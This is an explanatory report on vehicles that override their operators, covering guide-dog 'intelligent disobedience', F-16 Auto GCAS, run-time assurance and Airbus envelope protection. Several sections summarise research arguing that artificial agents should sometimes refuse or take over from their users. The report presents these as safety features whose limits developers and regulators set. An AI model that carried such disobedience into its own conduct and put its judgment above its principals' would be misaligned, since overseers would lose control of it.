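# Vehicles that override their human operators in the air, on land and at sea

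## What it means for a vehicle to override its operator

Some aircraft, cars, drones and underwater vehicles can override their operators. They may carry out only part of a command, ignore it, take a different route to the same place, or take the controls for a few seconds. Designers usually give a vehicle this authority to prevent a crash or keep it out of a forbidden area. Researchers often introduce such vehicles by comparing them to guide dogs, which have refused to step into traffic since the 1920s.

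A guide dog and its handler divide the work of crossing a street. The Seeing Eye, the oldest guide dog school in the United States, explains in *Seeing Eye Dogs* that the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for a car that turns right on red or runs the light, and if there is one, the dog stays put until it is safe to go. The school calls this intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command to protect the person who gave it. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 British guide dog owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day*, and the owners praised safe behaviour in traffic most. One had said "forward" twice on the way to the shops, and the dog refused both times because a car was signalling a turn.

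Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, traces the method to the school's head trainer in the 1930s, Elliot "Jack" Humphrey. Trainers of police and protection dogs at the time wanted complete submission, but Humphrey told his instructors to speak a command as a request, which the dog would follow if it was safe. Training the handler mattered as much, since a blind person cannot know when it is safe to start. The handler had to give the command and then wait for the pull of the harness before taking a step. The dog's refusal works because the handler has agreed beforehand to follow the dog. A vehicle needs a mechanical counterpart to that agreement. Its computer must either sit between the operator's controls and the wheels, rudder or motors, or be able to move those parts itself.

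### Four forms of override

The operator is the person whose commands the vehicle normally follows: a pilot, a driver, a remote pilot, a remote assistant who helps a driverless car from an office, or the planner who loads a mission into an underwater vehicle. An override is any act by which the vehicle does something other than what the operator is commanding. There are four forms:

- To limit a command is to carry it out only up to a boundary that the vehicle enforces. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, imagine a powered wheelchair on a congested road that slows down while its driver keeps pressing the accelerator.
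- To refuse a command is not to carry it out, which leaves the vehicle as it was or stopped. A drone that will not fly into the wall its pilot is steering it towards refuses.
- To reroute is to keep the operator's destination or goal and change the path, as a guide robot would if it led its handler to the same address by a street with a safer crossing.
- To take over is to replace the operator's control with the vehicle's own for a time. Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter, does this when it pulls the aircraft up from a dive because the pilot has not. The vehicle then hands back control.

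Dog trainers tend not to distinguish between some of these. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) includes among its examples both a dog that stops short of a bus because of the gap at the door and a dog that picks a detour round construction work. The bus passenger has to think of something else to do, while the pedestrian is still on the way to their destination. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning software, makes the same distinction between agents that abandon a goal when a command conflicts with their standing directives and agents that replan to reach it anyway. Refusing only requires a vehicle to recognise the danger, but rerouting also requires information about what the operator was trying to achieve.

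Whether a vehicle has refused a command or overridden its operator can depend on which command one considers. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn to get to a hospital faster. If the taxi instead drives on to the next legal turning, it has refused the manoeuvre and rerouted the trip.

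Any of the four forms of override may come with or without a cancel control, which is a switch, pedal or amount of force that lets the operator stop the override. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that whether a user can overrule a refusal should depend on whom the refusal protects. Users could force through a command that endangers only themselves, or in an emergency one that endangers the machine, but not one that endangers bystanders, who have no say in the risk. This rule is hard to apply consistently. In their table, users can challenge a refusal that protects them, but elsewhere in the paper they list a robot guide dog that stops for a driver running a red light among the cases where the human should not be able to challenge the refusal.

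A warning, such as an alarm that sounds as a car drifts from its lane, is not an override, because the driver's command stays in force and the driver may ignore the alarm. Nor does a vehicle override its operator when a flat battery or broken motor prevents it from complying. Full autonomy also falls outside the definition, because nobody is giving the vehicle moment-to-moment commands that it could override. A driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian is therefore not overriding anyone, but it does override a remote assistant if it stays where it is after being told to proceed.

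### False and missed overrides

An override system can err by acting against a safe command (a false override) or by letting through a command that leads to harm it could have prevented (a missed override). Guide dogs are prone to similar errors. In interviews with Craigon and colleagues, owners described overconfident dogs that chose the route without heeding directions, and dogs that became unpredictable near traffic when frightened, distracted or close to home. We can't tell how often either happens, because the researchers collected owners' stories and did not count errors.

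Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other because the vehicle must act on an estimate of harm that has not happened yet. It uses sensor readings and a model of how it and its surroundings will move to estimate, explicitly or implicitly, the probability *p* that the command will end in harm. The designer sets a threshold, and the vehicle overrides the command when *p* exceeds it. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous commands but also more safe ones that look dangerous, while raising it blocks fewer of both.

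Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what each error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false override and *M* the cost of a missed one. Overriding risks paying *F* with probability 1 − *p*, and obeying risks paying *M* with probability *p*, so overriding is the better bet when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false override is as harmful as a missed one, the vehicle should act only when harm from the operator's command is more likely than not. If a missed override is 99 times as harmful, the vehicle should act once that probability reaches 1%. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, keep their model simple by penalising disobeying a harmless command and obeying a harmful one equally, at −1 each. The two are rarely equally bad in real vehicles. Still, a false override can do more than annoy the operator, and *F* can be as large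 as *M*, so a very low threshold is not always justified. A car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that pushes its own nose down near the ground may not recover.

Because dangerous commands are rare, even a system that classifies 99% of commands correctly can be wrong in most of its overrides. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a system catches 99% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it will override about 101, and about 100 of those overrides will be false. An operator will probably come to see that system as broken and look for the cancel control. A system that watches every command therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1% for even half of its overrides to be right.

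Better sensors and better prediction can reduce both errors at once. Waiting until the last moment reduces false overrides, because an operator who has seen the hazard will usually have corrected by then, and one who has not corrected probably needs help. But a late manoeuvre has to be more violent and leaves less room for mistakes in the measurements.

Missed overrides are also easier to count than false ones, because a missed override often ends in wreckage and an investigation. A correct override leaves the vehicle undamaged, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it to show that it was needed. An operator who never saw the hazard may well report a correct override as a false one.

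### Scales of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and computers long before anyone wrote about disobedient robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. (A teleoperator is a machine that a person works from a distance.) Their report contained a ten-level scale of automation that later writers applied well beyond the sea. It is best known in the general wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

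1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
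10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

In 1978 the upper levels were mostly theoretical. Sheridan and Verplank did not think the technology for fully autonomous undersea robots existed, and they favoured adding modest computer aids to teleoperators and leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people.

Level 10 is a poor description of an override, because the scale measures how much of the choosing the computer does and has no level for a person and a computer giving conflicting commands at the same moment. A vehicle that was always at level 10 would have no operator in any useful sense. Vehicles that override people mostly operate at much lower levels and jump to a high one when they intervene. An F-16 flown by hand is near the bottom of the scale until Auto GCAS acts, and is near the top for the few seconds that the system is in control. The scale therefore describes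 moments of operation better than whole vehicles. The closest thing on it to a cancel control is the veto at level 6, though people often cancel an override after it has begun.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the levels of vehicle autonomy to artificial agents in general and asks what disobedience would look like at each. A level 0 agent has no autonomy and can only seem to disobey, by malfunctioning or misunderstanding. A level 1 agent supports the person and disobeys by interrupting or correcting them without being asked. A level 2 agent recognises when to ignore an input, and a level 3 agent takes control from the person for a limited time. She describes level 3 as the exact opposite of an automated car handing control to its driver. A level 4 agent already runs itself within constraints and would disobey by breaking them, as a driverless car might exceed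 its speed limit for a passenger in a medical crisis. A level 5 agent could disobey only by rejecting its mission.

The guide dog is at level 2 when it stands still at the kerb and at level 3 when it pulls its handler round an obstacle, because it is then steering both of them. Refusals by vehicles belong at level 2 and takeovers at level 3. Limiting also seems to belong at level 2, where Mirsky gives the example of a wheelchair that blends its user's steering with the goal of navigating safely. Rerouting has no level of its own. The speeding car at level 4 does not override an operator, because it breaks a rule set by its makers rather than anyone's command.

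Mirsky also claims that existing examples of level 3 are mainly in navigation, where vehicles under water, on land and in the air can override a human operator. She argues that this is because navigation is a comparatively shallow problem. The goal is clear (get there safely), the rules are well defined (traffic law, for instance), and the sensors supply reliable data in real time. Surgery, education and mental health care have layered goals, require a good deal of guessing at what people intend, and provide sparse or late feedback. Her example of level 3 outside navigation, a surgical robot that halts a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding, is hypothetical.

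The explanation is plausible, but the evidence she offers for the claim is thin. She cites four research papers, which are individual examples rather than a survey. Two are on aircraft, one is on cars and one is on teleoperated robots, and she also cites the last at level 2. Her reasons also apply unevenly. Sensors can reliably measure an aircraft's altitude and speed in real time, but they are less reliable at a crowded junction and less reliable still in murky water. There may be another reason, which she does not give. A vehicle can often take a simple action, such as stopping or climbing, that is safe for long enough to let the person sort things out, while surgery and teaching have no equivalent.

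### The dispute over the word "disobedience"

Some roboticists dislike calling this behaviour disobedience. According to Mirsky, Matthias Scheutz, who works on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, objects that a machine cannot genuinely disobey, because its developers programmed the behaviour. She replies that the machine is disobeying its user, even if its developers intended every refusal.

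Scheutz puts the point differently in his own summary of the talk she cites, which appears in the programme of a workshop on rebellion and disobedience at AAMAS (2023), a conference on autonomous agents. He says that we neither have nor want "rebel robots", and that we need robots that understand enough of our normative expectations to work out when they should reject an instruction. He is evidently not against refusal, since he writes in *Why robots need to be able to say no* that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey", but he seems to object to the picture of a machine in revolt.

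Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) propose a more demanding test in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*. They separate true disobedience from behaviour that simply fails to conform, and hold that an agent truly disobeys only if it has some understanding of the command it violates. By this test, a drone that stops at the edge of a restricted zone while its pilot pushes the stick forward is not disobeying. It compares its position with a stored boundary, and might stop in the same way if the wind had carried it there. Mirsky cites the requirement with approval, which is awkward for her because many vehicles that override people would fail it.

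The looser usage also causes problems. *Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction (RaD-HRI)*, a workshop proposal by Briggs, Law and colleagues with Mirsky among its organisers, describes robots that need to "act against their programming". That is hard to reconcile with Mirsky's reply to Scheutz, in which she grants that the programming produced the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer "non-compliance", partly because it does not tie a refusal to the machine's own motives. "Override" is plainer still, because it describes what happens to the command and makes no claim about what the machine understands. It also covers both the wheelchair that slows down and the aircraft that takes the controls.

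Mirsky's reply is right, however, that if developers wrote the conditions for a refusal, an operator who is refused is in conflict with a decision the developers made earlier, without seeing the situation. She therefore wants human developers who answer to regulators to keep control of the thresholds at which a machine acts on its own.

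## The F-16 system that pulls up when the pilot does not

The developers of Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, set its threshold by measuring how late pilots would pull out of a dive. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have fixed on a target, lost track of which way is up, or passed out from the acceleration of a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in late 2014.

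In May 2016 Auto GCAS saved an unconscious student pilot over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how he blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The F-16 went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A pull-up alarm sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor shouted "recover" three times over the radio. At about the third call Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. A blackout of this kind lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At that rate of descent, a typical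 pilot without Auto GCAS would probably have hit the ground before recovering.

### How the system decides

Auto GCAS needs no sensors beyond those the aircraft already carries. Mark Skoog, who managed the test project at NASA, set out its working in a 2009 briefing (Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*), and the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list fill in the end of the sequence:

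1. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's position and motion, and a stored digital map supplies the height of the terrain.
2. The software scans the map around the aircraft's possible paths, groups the terrain points by distance, and keeps the highest point in each group. This reduces a landscape to a simple profile of height against distance.
3. It repeatedly simulates the recovery that the aircraft would fly if it started now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The simulation allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
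4. It compares the simulated recovery with the terrain profile, adding a buffer for errors in both. As long as the recovery clears the profile, the pilot's commands go through untouched.
5. When the recovery would touch the buffered profile, the autopilot takes over and flies the manoeuvre that the software has been simulating.
6. It hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The system notifies the pilot when the manoeuvre starts and ends, and records data about it.

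The comparison in step 4 uses the escape path, not the pilot's plans, so Auto GCAS doesn't have to distinguish a dive that is an attack run from one that is a mistake. It only has to calculate, from aerodynamics and terrain, whether the aircraft can still escape. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning or neural network.

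The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll and pull. A computer could work out a better escape for each situation, perhaps by turning away from a ridge, but engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance and pilots can recognise it. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots took to the manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.

### Why it waits until the last moment

The designers ranked three requirements for the system. In Skoog's wording, it must first do no harm, which means manoeuvring only when this is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Second, it must not impede the pilot's mission, and third, it must prevent collisions.

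The first requirement mostly covers when Auto GCAS must not start a recovery. It must not do so during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, at an excessive angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The last condition matters because a false reading could make the recovery itself cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that leads the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. The designers accept that, in all these conditions, the system may not override the pilot when it is needed.

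The second requirement determines when the system takes over. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, so a system that pulled up at the first sign of danger would constantly interrupt them. The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to ground collision avoidance warns that needless fly-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot.

Under the threshold rule, the harm of a false fly-up has to include the protection lost on every later flight if pilots respond by switching the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The unwanted 5 g pull alone does little harm compared with a crash, so counting only that would seem to favor acting early.

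To find out how long the system should wait before pulling up, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured the "time available" at the start of each recovery, which is the number of seconds left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a fly-up that begins with less time available should rarely surprise one.

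Time is a more useful measure here than height. A thousand feet is ample in a shallow descent but far too little in a steep, fast one, while 1.5 seconds is about the same margin in both.

### A dive in numbers

Take an F-16 diving at 45° and 800 feet per second, about 545 miles per hour. During the pull, the wings and body produce lift of *n* = 5 times the aircraft's weight. Gravity works against the turn with a component of cos *γ*, where *γ* is the dive angle, so the flight path bends upwards at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos *γ*)/*V*. Meanwhile the aircraft descends at *V* sin *γ*. If the speed *V* stays constant, adding up the descent until the aircraft is level gives

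height lost in the pull = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)].

With *g* at 32.2 feet per second squared, the aircraft loses about 1,400 feet in the pull. Before the pull takes hold, it sinks at 566 feet per second. If the delay and the roll together take one second, an assumption for this example, the aircraft loses about 1,970 feet in the whole recovery. With an assumed buffer of 200 feet, Auto GCAS would take over at about 2,170 feet above flat ground.

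At this rate of descent, the pilots' 1.5 seconds equals about 850 feet, so the trigger has to lie between 1,970 feet, below which it would be useless, and roughly 2,820 feet, above which it would be a nuisance. All allowances for an imprecise map, a navigation error or a slow roll have to fit within that range. In a 20° dive at the same speed, the same method gives a trigger of only about 770 feet. Speed matters even more than dive angle, because the height used in the pull grows with the square of the speed.

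A real dive gives a rough check on the formula. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* also describes a 2021 incident over the Pacific, in which the system took over an F-22 fighter that was at 4,520 feet and pointing 42° down at some 800 miles per hour. The aircraft got as low as 1,730 feet, so the recovery used 2,790 feet, close to the formula's figure of about 2,660 feet for the pull alone. The remaining 130 feet or so leaves almost no time for a delay and a roll, so the aircraft probably slowed down or pulled more than 5 g. The F-22 also has a different trigger from the F-16, so the incident is a check only on the height a recovery uses, not on when the system acts.

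### What the pilot can cancel

The pilot can interrupt a fly-up in progress or turn the whole system off. Lockheed Martin calls interrupting a fly-up a "pilot override", the opposite of how this report uses the word. Hobbs and colleagues also describe two settings, a normal one and a minimum one that shrinks the buffers for low-level flying but provides less protection. They report that having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

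A pilot who knows that he is disoriented can also press a button to start the recovery, without waiting for the system to trigger it. Skoog's test crews used this function when the control room called off a run.

An unconscious pilot, like the Arizona student, cannot use the cancel control, so it does not interfere with the rescue. A disoriented pilot who is convinced that he is flying level, however, could cancel a correct fly-up because it feels wrong. Still, The Aviationist cites the Air Force as saying that disorientation was the most common cause of the emergencies in which Auto GCAS saved an aircraft, so many disoriented pilots have evidently let the fly-up finish.

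### The record

Skoog counted 22 years of development on an experimental F-16 before the system reached squadrons, with over 2,500 automatic recoveries. One of these saved the test aircraft in 1995. In the final campaign, crews aimed at a mountain peak and began with at least four seconds of reaction time, then worked down to 1.5. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter squadrons, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without failure.

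The published counts of saves differ:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin, undated | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| US Air Force in 2022, cited by The Aviationist | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | not given |

The first row comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The F-16 figures may differ only because the organisations updated their pages at different times, but they do disagree about the F-22. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts only one, in Alaska in 2020, when a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft past vertical in cloud. Lockheed Martin said it was following an internal Defense Department review and lacked the data to analyse the F-22 events as it does F-16 ones.

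In one of the disputed saves, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, an F-22 pilot heard the system's alert at 1,540 feet and recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it as a save because he had been unaware of his altitude and, without the alert, would probably have hit the water or gone below his minimum height. That is a reasonable way to judge the system's value, but the incident should not be counted as an override. The Pacific dive should be, because the aircraft took control, although nobody can prove that the pilot would not have pulled up in time.

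False overrides are harder to assess, because these totals only cover saves. The flawless test record shows that fly-ups worked when crews set out to trigger them, but not that false ones never occur on ordinary training flights. The Air Force ought to have the data for a proper count, because every activation must be recorded.

The research laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal crashes of this kind. A dozen or so saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure. Testing it would require knowing how many equipped aircraft have flown into the ground anyway.

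### Crashes it did not prevent

Some of the aircraft that crashed did not have the system. A 2001 crash killed Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. A test squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command said they "could have been saved" by a fly-up if their jet had been equipped. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared on a night mission, and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up installation. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had said a computer fault kept him from determining his altitude and that he was ejecting. It is doubtful that Auto GCAS would have helped, since the fault might have disabled it too.

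In South Korea in May 2023, an F-16 partially lost electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in less than 30 seconds the failures spread to the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion, and to Auto GCAS. The U.S. Air Force accident report describes a false horizon on the instruments with no failure warning. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover, and ejected safely at 710 feet.

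A second F-16 crashed in South Korea that December after its navigation unit failed in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Such failures are a serious weakness for Auto GCAS, because a single fault can deprive both the pilot of a horizon and the system of the data it needs. The system's requirements rank doing no harm above preventing a crash, so it is designed not to intervene when its data is unreliable.

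### Other aircraft and mid-air collisions

Popular Science reported that by 2022 the system was on every active F-22, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. The F-22 has a cruder version. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude, a "line in the sky", and the software treats that as the ground wherever the aircraft is. The F-35 was due to get Auto GCAS in about 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, but an accelerated programme delivered it in 2019.

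The US Navy has been slower to adopt automatic recovery. Its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft carry a system that warns of terrain but leaves the recovery to the pilot. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy wrote that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, and in November 2025 it began looking for suppliers. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that installation would go ahead.

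Israel is also adding the system to its F-16s. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported a defence ministry contract for the work worth tens of millions of dollars, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) said in December that installation would come soon. Older aircraft are expensive to convert because the system must be able to move the control surfaces. Taiwan's early F-16s have analogue flight controls, so each needs new wiring, structural work and a special flight computer. FlightGlobal cites reports that the work will not be finished until 2028.

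The air-to-air version, Auto ACAS, has to avoid another aircraft that may also be manoeuvring. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base attributes about a quarter of the F-16's operations-related mishaps to aerial collisions. Aircraft with Auto ACAS exchange their positions by data link 20 times a second, and if two are about to collide, their computers coordinate a pair of manoeuvres to separate them. If the other aircraft has no data link, the system can use radar tracks instead. Hobbs and colleagues write that Auto ACAS chooses among nine manoeuvres, whereas the F-16's ground system has one. Warrior Maven reported 19 early test flights with two aircraft and one with three.

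A fighter that dodges another aircraft at low level might fly into a hill, so the developers combined the two systems as Auto ICAS, which rejects any evasive maneuver that would make the fighter hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory once described Auto ICAS as close to entering service, and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), from the US military's media service DVIDS, still presented it as something the team had developed. There is little sign that it had reached ordinary squadrons by 2026.

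### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this kind of system run-time assurance. A main controller operates the vehicle while a monitor checks that it still has a safe escape. If the next command would leave no safe escape, a switch passes control to a backup whose behaviour engineers already trust. This form of run-time assurance is called the Simplex architecture. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the main controller and the roll-and-pull manoeuvre is the backup.

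Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an allowed set of states from a safe set. The allowed set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and the safe set contains only those from which the backup can still keep it that way. A monitor that checked only for contact with the ground would always act too late. An F-16 that is 500 feet up in the 45° dive above is still in the allowed set, because it has not hit anything, but it left the safe set 1,500 feet earlier.

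In each cycle, the monitor takes the pilot's or main controller's command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and predicts the state it would produce a moment later. It then simulates the backup from that state. The command that reaches the vehicle is

- *u*<sub>des</sub>, if the simulated backup stays in the allowed set and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain safely;
- *u*<sub>b</sub>, the backup command, if it does not.

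An override system may make a car safe by stopping it, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers may have it fly a repeating circle instead. The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the pilot. If it did so as soon as the danger eased, a pilot still pushing the nose down would trigger it again, and control could switch rapidly between pilot and system. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

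Engineers like this approach because they do not have to prove the main controller safe. Nobody can verify a human pilot, or at present most neural networks, to the standards of flight software. Engineers can verify a monitor and a fixed manoeuvre, and the proof still holds if someone replaces the main controller. However, it depends on the sensors and the model of the vehicle, as the South Korean power failure showed. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for using this approach in unmanned aircraft.

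Switching is also abrupt, since the operator has full control one moment and none the next. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on a research F-16, describes a shift of interest towards safety filters, which alter a command only as much as necessary. When a system has several monitors, their backups can also conflict. An aircraft heading for both a hillside and a forbidden zone may have to avoid the hillside first, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the climb could carry it into the zone.

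## Airliner controls that act against the pilot

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot's commands alone until a crash is seconds away, whereas the computers on an Airbus airliner interpret every command from take-off to landing. Their flight-control software keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load whatever the pilot commands, which engineers call envelope protection. The A320, certified in 1988, was the first airliner with a full set of these limits, and Airbus has built them into its later designs.

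### What the sidestick commands

In an older airliner, the pilot's control column moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. The pilot judges how far to move it. An Airbus pilot instead uses a sidestick to specify what the aircraft should do. Pulling the stick back commands a load factor, which is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g. The computers work out how far to move the elevator to produce it at the current speed. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. When the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft holds its path at 1 g. Limits are easy to add to such a system because the computers can cap the load factor or roll rate that the pilot requests.

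A control law is the set of rules that turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, which applies when everything is working, the computers keep the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g, or between 0 and 2 g when the wing slats are out. They keep pitch between 15° nose-down and 30° nose-up, and the upper limit falls to 25° as the aircraft slows. They also limit bank and correct an overspeed.

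The limit on angle of attack prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU (2015), describes how it works on the A321. Above a threshold called AlphaProt, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot lets go, the computers move the elevator to bring the angle back to AlphaProt. Pulling the stick fully back can raise the angle only as far as a higher threshold, AlphaMax. Both thresholds fall as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. A related function sets the engines to full thrust if the aircraft gets too close to a stall, whatever the position of the thrust levers.

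Envelope protection overrides the pilot in two ways. It limits the pilot's commands when it holds the aircraft at AlphaMax, the maximum angle of attack it allows, while the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. It takes over when it lowers the nose or increases thrust without a command from the pilot.

These protections depend on reliable data. If sensors disagree or computers fail, the aircraft drops to alternate law, which keeps some protections and loses others depending on the fault. More serious failures lead to direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly and no limits remain. The design has no dedicated control for cancelling the protections, but a crew can force a change of law by switching off the units that supply the data.

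### Hard and soft limits

Airbus limits are "hard", meaning that in normal law no amount of force on the stick will take the aircraft past them. Boeing chose "soft" limits for its fly-by-wire 777. As the pilot approaches a limit, motors push back on the controls with increasing force as a warning, but the pilot can always exceed the limit by pushing or pulling hard enough.

Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots use the aircraft's full performance. Few airline pilots have ever flown at 2.5 g. If another aircraft appeared dead ahead, a pilot without protection would have to approach the limit cautiously for fear of stalling or damaging the aircraft, whereas an A320 pilot can put the stick hard over at once. The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may be right to risk damaging the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground.

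Critics of hard limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine near San Francisco. The crew mishandled the failure, and the aircraft rolled into a near-vertical dive. They recovered at about 10,000 feet, but the pull-out damaged the tail because it reached an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have fallen out of level flight.

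The formula used earlier for the F-16 gives a rough idea of what the harder pull was worth. In a vertical dive cos *γ* is zero, so

height lost in the pull = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[*n* / (*n* − 1)].

At an assumed 800 feet per second, a steady 5.5 g pull-up takes about 4,000 feet of altitude and a 2.5 g pull-up about 10,200. The extra 6,200 feet is less than the 747 had left, so a hard limit of 2.5 g would not necessarily have caused a crash, and the incident is weaker evidence for soft limits than it first appears. At a higher speed, though, the margin could have disappeared.

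In their arguments, both companies assume that the aircraft is measuring its own state correctly, but it was not doing so on Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 or the two 737 MAX flights that crashed.

### Qantas 72: a filter that let a false reading through

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. Neither pilot had commanded the drop, and the air was smooth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its findings in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011).

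The A330 has three air-data units, which supply the flight control computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. Two minutes before the nose dropped, unit 1 began sending brief wrong values without marking them as invalid. Many of them arose because the unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so the computers could receive a different measurement labelled as angle of attack. The investigators never established what triggered this. They thought a software bug or radio interference unlikely, and they could not determine whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

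For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single wild reading cannot shift much. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way, making the correct reading from the left side look like the faulty one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and protected it with a filter:

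1. They compared all three readings 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they ignored the current readings for 1.2 seconds and kept using the last good value.
3. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, they rejected that air-data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without first checking it against the median.

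The flaw was in step 4. A spike shorter than one second started the 1.2-second wait, and another spike happened to be present when the wait ended. Sensor 1's reading was then 50.6° and sensor 2's was 2.3°, so the computers accepted an average of about 26°, far into a stall. They moved the elevator 10° to lower the nose. Stall protection contributed 4° of this, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers contributed the other 6°.

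Simulations indicated that the spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the wait ended. However, to guard against sudden errors, the software also limited how fast the accepted value could change, so the false angle faded slowly. The captain pulled back immediately, but his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have dropped to alternate law and switched stall protection off.

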